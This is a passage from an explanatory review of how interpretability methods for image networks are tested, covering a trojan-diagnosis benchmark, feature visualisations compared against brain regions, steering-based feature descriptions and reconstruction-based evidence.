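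Another of the best methods uses optimised images to find natural ones that people can easily describe. It first synthesises patches that fool the classifier, then searches a collection of natural patches for ones that produce similar activations, and keeps those that fool the classifier most effectively.

Finding a fault in practice would probably be harder. Participants only had to recognise the trigger in a short list, and planted triggers tend to produce unusually strong associations. But twelve triggers are a small sample, and a method that fails on them could still be useful for other faults.

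*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition based on the same benchmark. The entries set a new record, but the organisers still say that it "remains challenging to help humans reliably diagnose trojans", their term for planted triggers.

### Regions of the brain

Feature visualisations can also be checked against findings from neuroscience. Decades of experiments have shown, for example, that one region of the visual cortex responds mainly to faces and another to scenes. Bladon and Bent optimised images for seven brain regions in TRIBE v2, an existing model that predicts brain responses, and compared the results with what those regions are known to respond to.

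The images for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, were full of small edges. The patterns became larger and more organised from V1 to V4, in line with what neuroscientists know about these areas. The images for the motion area MT contained streaks like motion blur, even though the program was optimising a single still picture. The images for the face region contained eyes and noses. Those for the scene region contained only parallel straight lines, which the researchers decline to call scenes or buildings.

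The image prior and the settings were the same for every region, so the differences between the images must come from the model. But the researchers knew which region each image was for when they judged it, and they didn't show the images to anyone else. Knowing that a region prefers scenes and buildings makes parallel lines look like a partial success, but someone who didn't know would hardly have guessed it from the lines. A fairer test would be to shuffle the 35 images and ask people to sort them by region.

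The most activating run for the face region wasn't clearly the most face-like, so the researchers recommend choosing images by eye from several runs. This makes sense for finding a readable picture, but it weakens the comparison with known preferences, because anyone who picks the most face-like result for a face region is partly using the known preference to select the evidence for it. Showing all the runs, or choosing one by a rule fixed in advance, would avoid this.

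In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) used scanner recordings of people watching films to fit a model that predicts brain responses from the activations of Inception V3, an image classifier. They then optimised images for five brain regions, showed them to people in a scanner, and measured how those regions responded.

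In each of two people, four of the five regions responded more to the images made for them than to those made for the other regions. If the images had no specific effect and the regions responded independently, a given person would show this result less than 1% of the time. Tested individually, the differences were significant for the face, body and scene regions in the first person, but only for the face region in the second.

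They then made images from the average prediction for four people and showed them to four others. The face and body regions and the visual area V3 responded significantly more to the images made for them. The scene region also responded more to its own images, but the difference was not significant. The effects therefore don't depend entirely on one person's brain or on a model fitted to that person.

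TRIBE v2 predicts that an optimised image activates the face region more strongly than a photograph of a face does. The experiment can't confirm this because it compared synthetic images only with one another. It also doesn't show which part of an image produced the response. Images optimised for a patch of cortex behind the scene region looked like upright bodies, which suggested a preference for bodies that nobody had described there. The researchers say this still needs to be tested experimentally.

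### Why some tests are stronger than others

When an image agrees with a known preference, the method has recovered something true, but a judge who knows what the image should show can easily overestimate the agreement. When the image disagrees, either the method or the model may be wrong. The lines in the image for the scene region could mean that the model never learned about scenes, or that optimisation found an easier way to activate the region.

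Predicting new responses is harder to fake, because each answer is checked against the network's activation. It also lets researchers compare different kinds of explanation on the same scale. But people can predict correctly for the wrong reason, as in the spaniel example. The result also holds only for the kinds of image tested, and the collapse at the 99th percentile shows that this range can be narrow.

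Intervention can separate causes that usually occur together. In the occlusion task, researchers changed one part of a photograph and measured the effect. In the planted-trigger tests, researchers knew the correct answer because they had created the cause. In the scanner study, researchers chose what each person saw and measured brain responses that the model had not been fitted to. Each experiment supports claims only about what the researchers changed. The scanner study shows that whole images affect certain brain regions. To show that the eyes or the outline of the face were responsible, the researchers would have needed to test edited versions of the same images.

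*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) uses two interventions on an aircraft classifier to separate the effect of an image region from that of an internal feature. One blurs the part of the photograph where a feature is most active, and the other sets the feature to zero. The controls blur a random region or zero a random feature. If blurring the landing gear lowered the classifier's score but zeroing the supposed "landing gear" feature didn't, the classifier would be using the landing gear through something other than that feature.

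*Understanding AI from the Inside* also proposes measuring how much an explanation helps people repair a model by taking the proportion of errors they fix with it and subtracting the proportion they fix without it. None of the experiments above measured this. Even in the trigger study, participants only had to identify the fault.

### Steering and reconstruction

Recent methods explain a feature by changing it inside the network instead of optimising pixels to activate it. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, use models that combine an image network with a language model. They give the image network a blank white picture, add the direction of one sparse-autoencoder feature to its activations, and prompt the language model to describe the picture. If the feature represents branches, the language model should describe branches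 even though the picture is blank.

To test a description, they had a diffusion model draw pictures from it and measured how often these activated the feature more than random photographs did. For the middle layer of the image network in Gemma 3, the figure was 68% with steering alone, 79% when the language model was given the five most activating photographs with the active areas highlighted, and 84% with both. Random directions of the same length scored much lower than real features, so the descriptions depend on the feature, not just the prompt.

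Steering can help with the problem of the dumbbell and the arm. For one feature, the language model described the top photographs as a bird on a branch among blossoms, while steering produced a description of dense, thin branches with berries. For more than 40% of the 300 features on which the two methods' scores differed most, the description from highlighted photographs named an animal and the one from steering named a background. This figure is weak evidence about features in general, because the researchers chose these 300 for the difference in scores.

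In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) use images to show the effect of changing a sparse feature. Their method, RecSAEI, takes the patch vectors of a real photograph, weakens or strengthens one feature, and passes the result to a decoder trained to reconstruct images from such vectors. One feature was most active on birds with pale tails, so it might have been responding to the colour, the pose or flight. Strengthening it made the tail whiter and did not change the pose.

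They tested the method with a version of the two-photograph task, but GPT-5.6-Terra, an AI model, took the place of the participants. The two test photographs had similar overall activations but very different values for the feature in question, so matching spaniels to spaniels would help much less than in the 2020 experiments. These are the results for features of the vision model DINOv3 on two sets of bird photographs, one of cars, and ImageNet:

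| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Photographs with high activation | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| The same, with reconstructions | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Photographs with high and low activation | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same, with reconstructions | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

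Adding reconstructions to a set of high- and low-activation photographs improved accuracy in seven of eight settings, four of which used a second vision model, but by at most 1.8 percentage points. Adding low-activation photographs to high-activation ones helped more in every setting, by up to 6.9 points. Some participants in Borowski's experiments also said that low-activation images were important to their decisions. Anyone who publishes visualisations could add such photographs with almost no extra work.

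The decoder is also an image prior, so it may add details that the feature doesn't encode. The researchers checked this indirectly by passing the edited images back through the vision model. For features of single patches, the activation changed in the intended direction only 64% of the time, so many of the reconstructions may not show what they are meant to. The activation changed as intended 87% of the time for features of the whole image, which the researchers changed by adjusting many patch features together.

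Using an AI model as the judge has its own risk, because the test data may contain shortcuts that can inflate the scores. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found such shortcuts in data for evaluating explanations of text models. The RecSAEI test avoids one obvious shortcut by using similar photographs. Repeating part of the test with people would show whether the reconstructions help them too.

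Both groups compare their methods with natural photographs, not with images made by optimising pixels. It would be easy to add optimised images to the RecSAEI test as another kind of evidence. Because its test photographs are so similar to each other, it would be a better test than the 2020 task of whether optimised images can isolate what a feature responds to.
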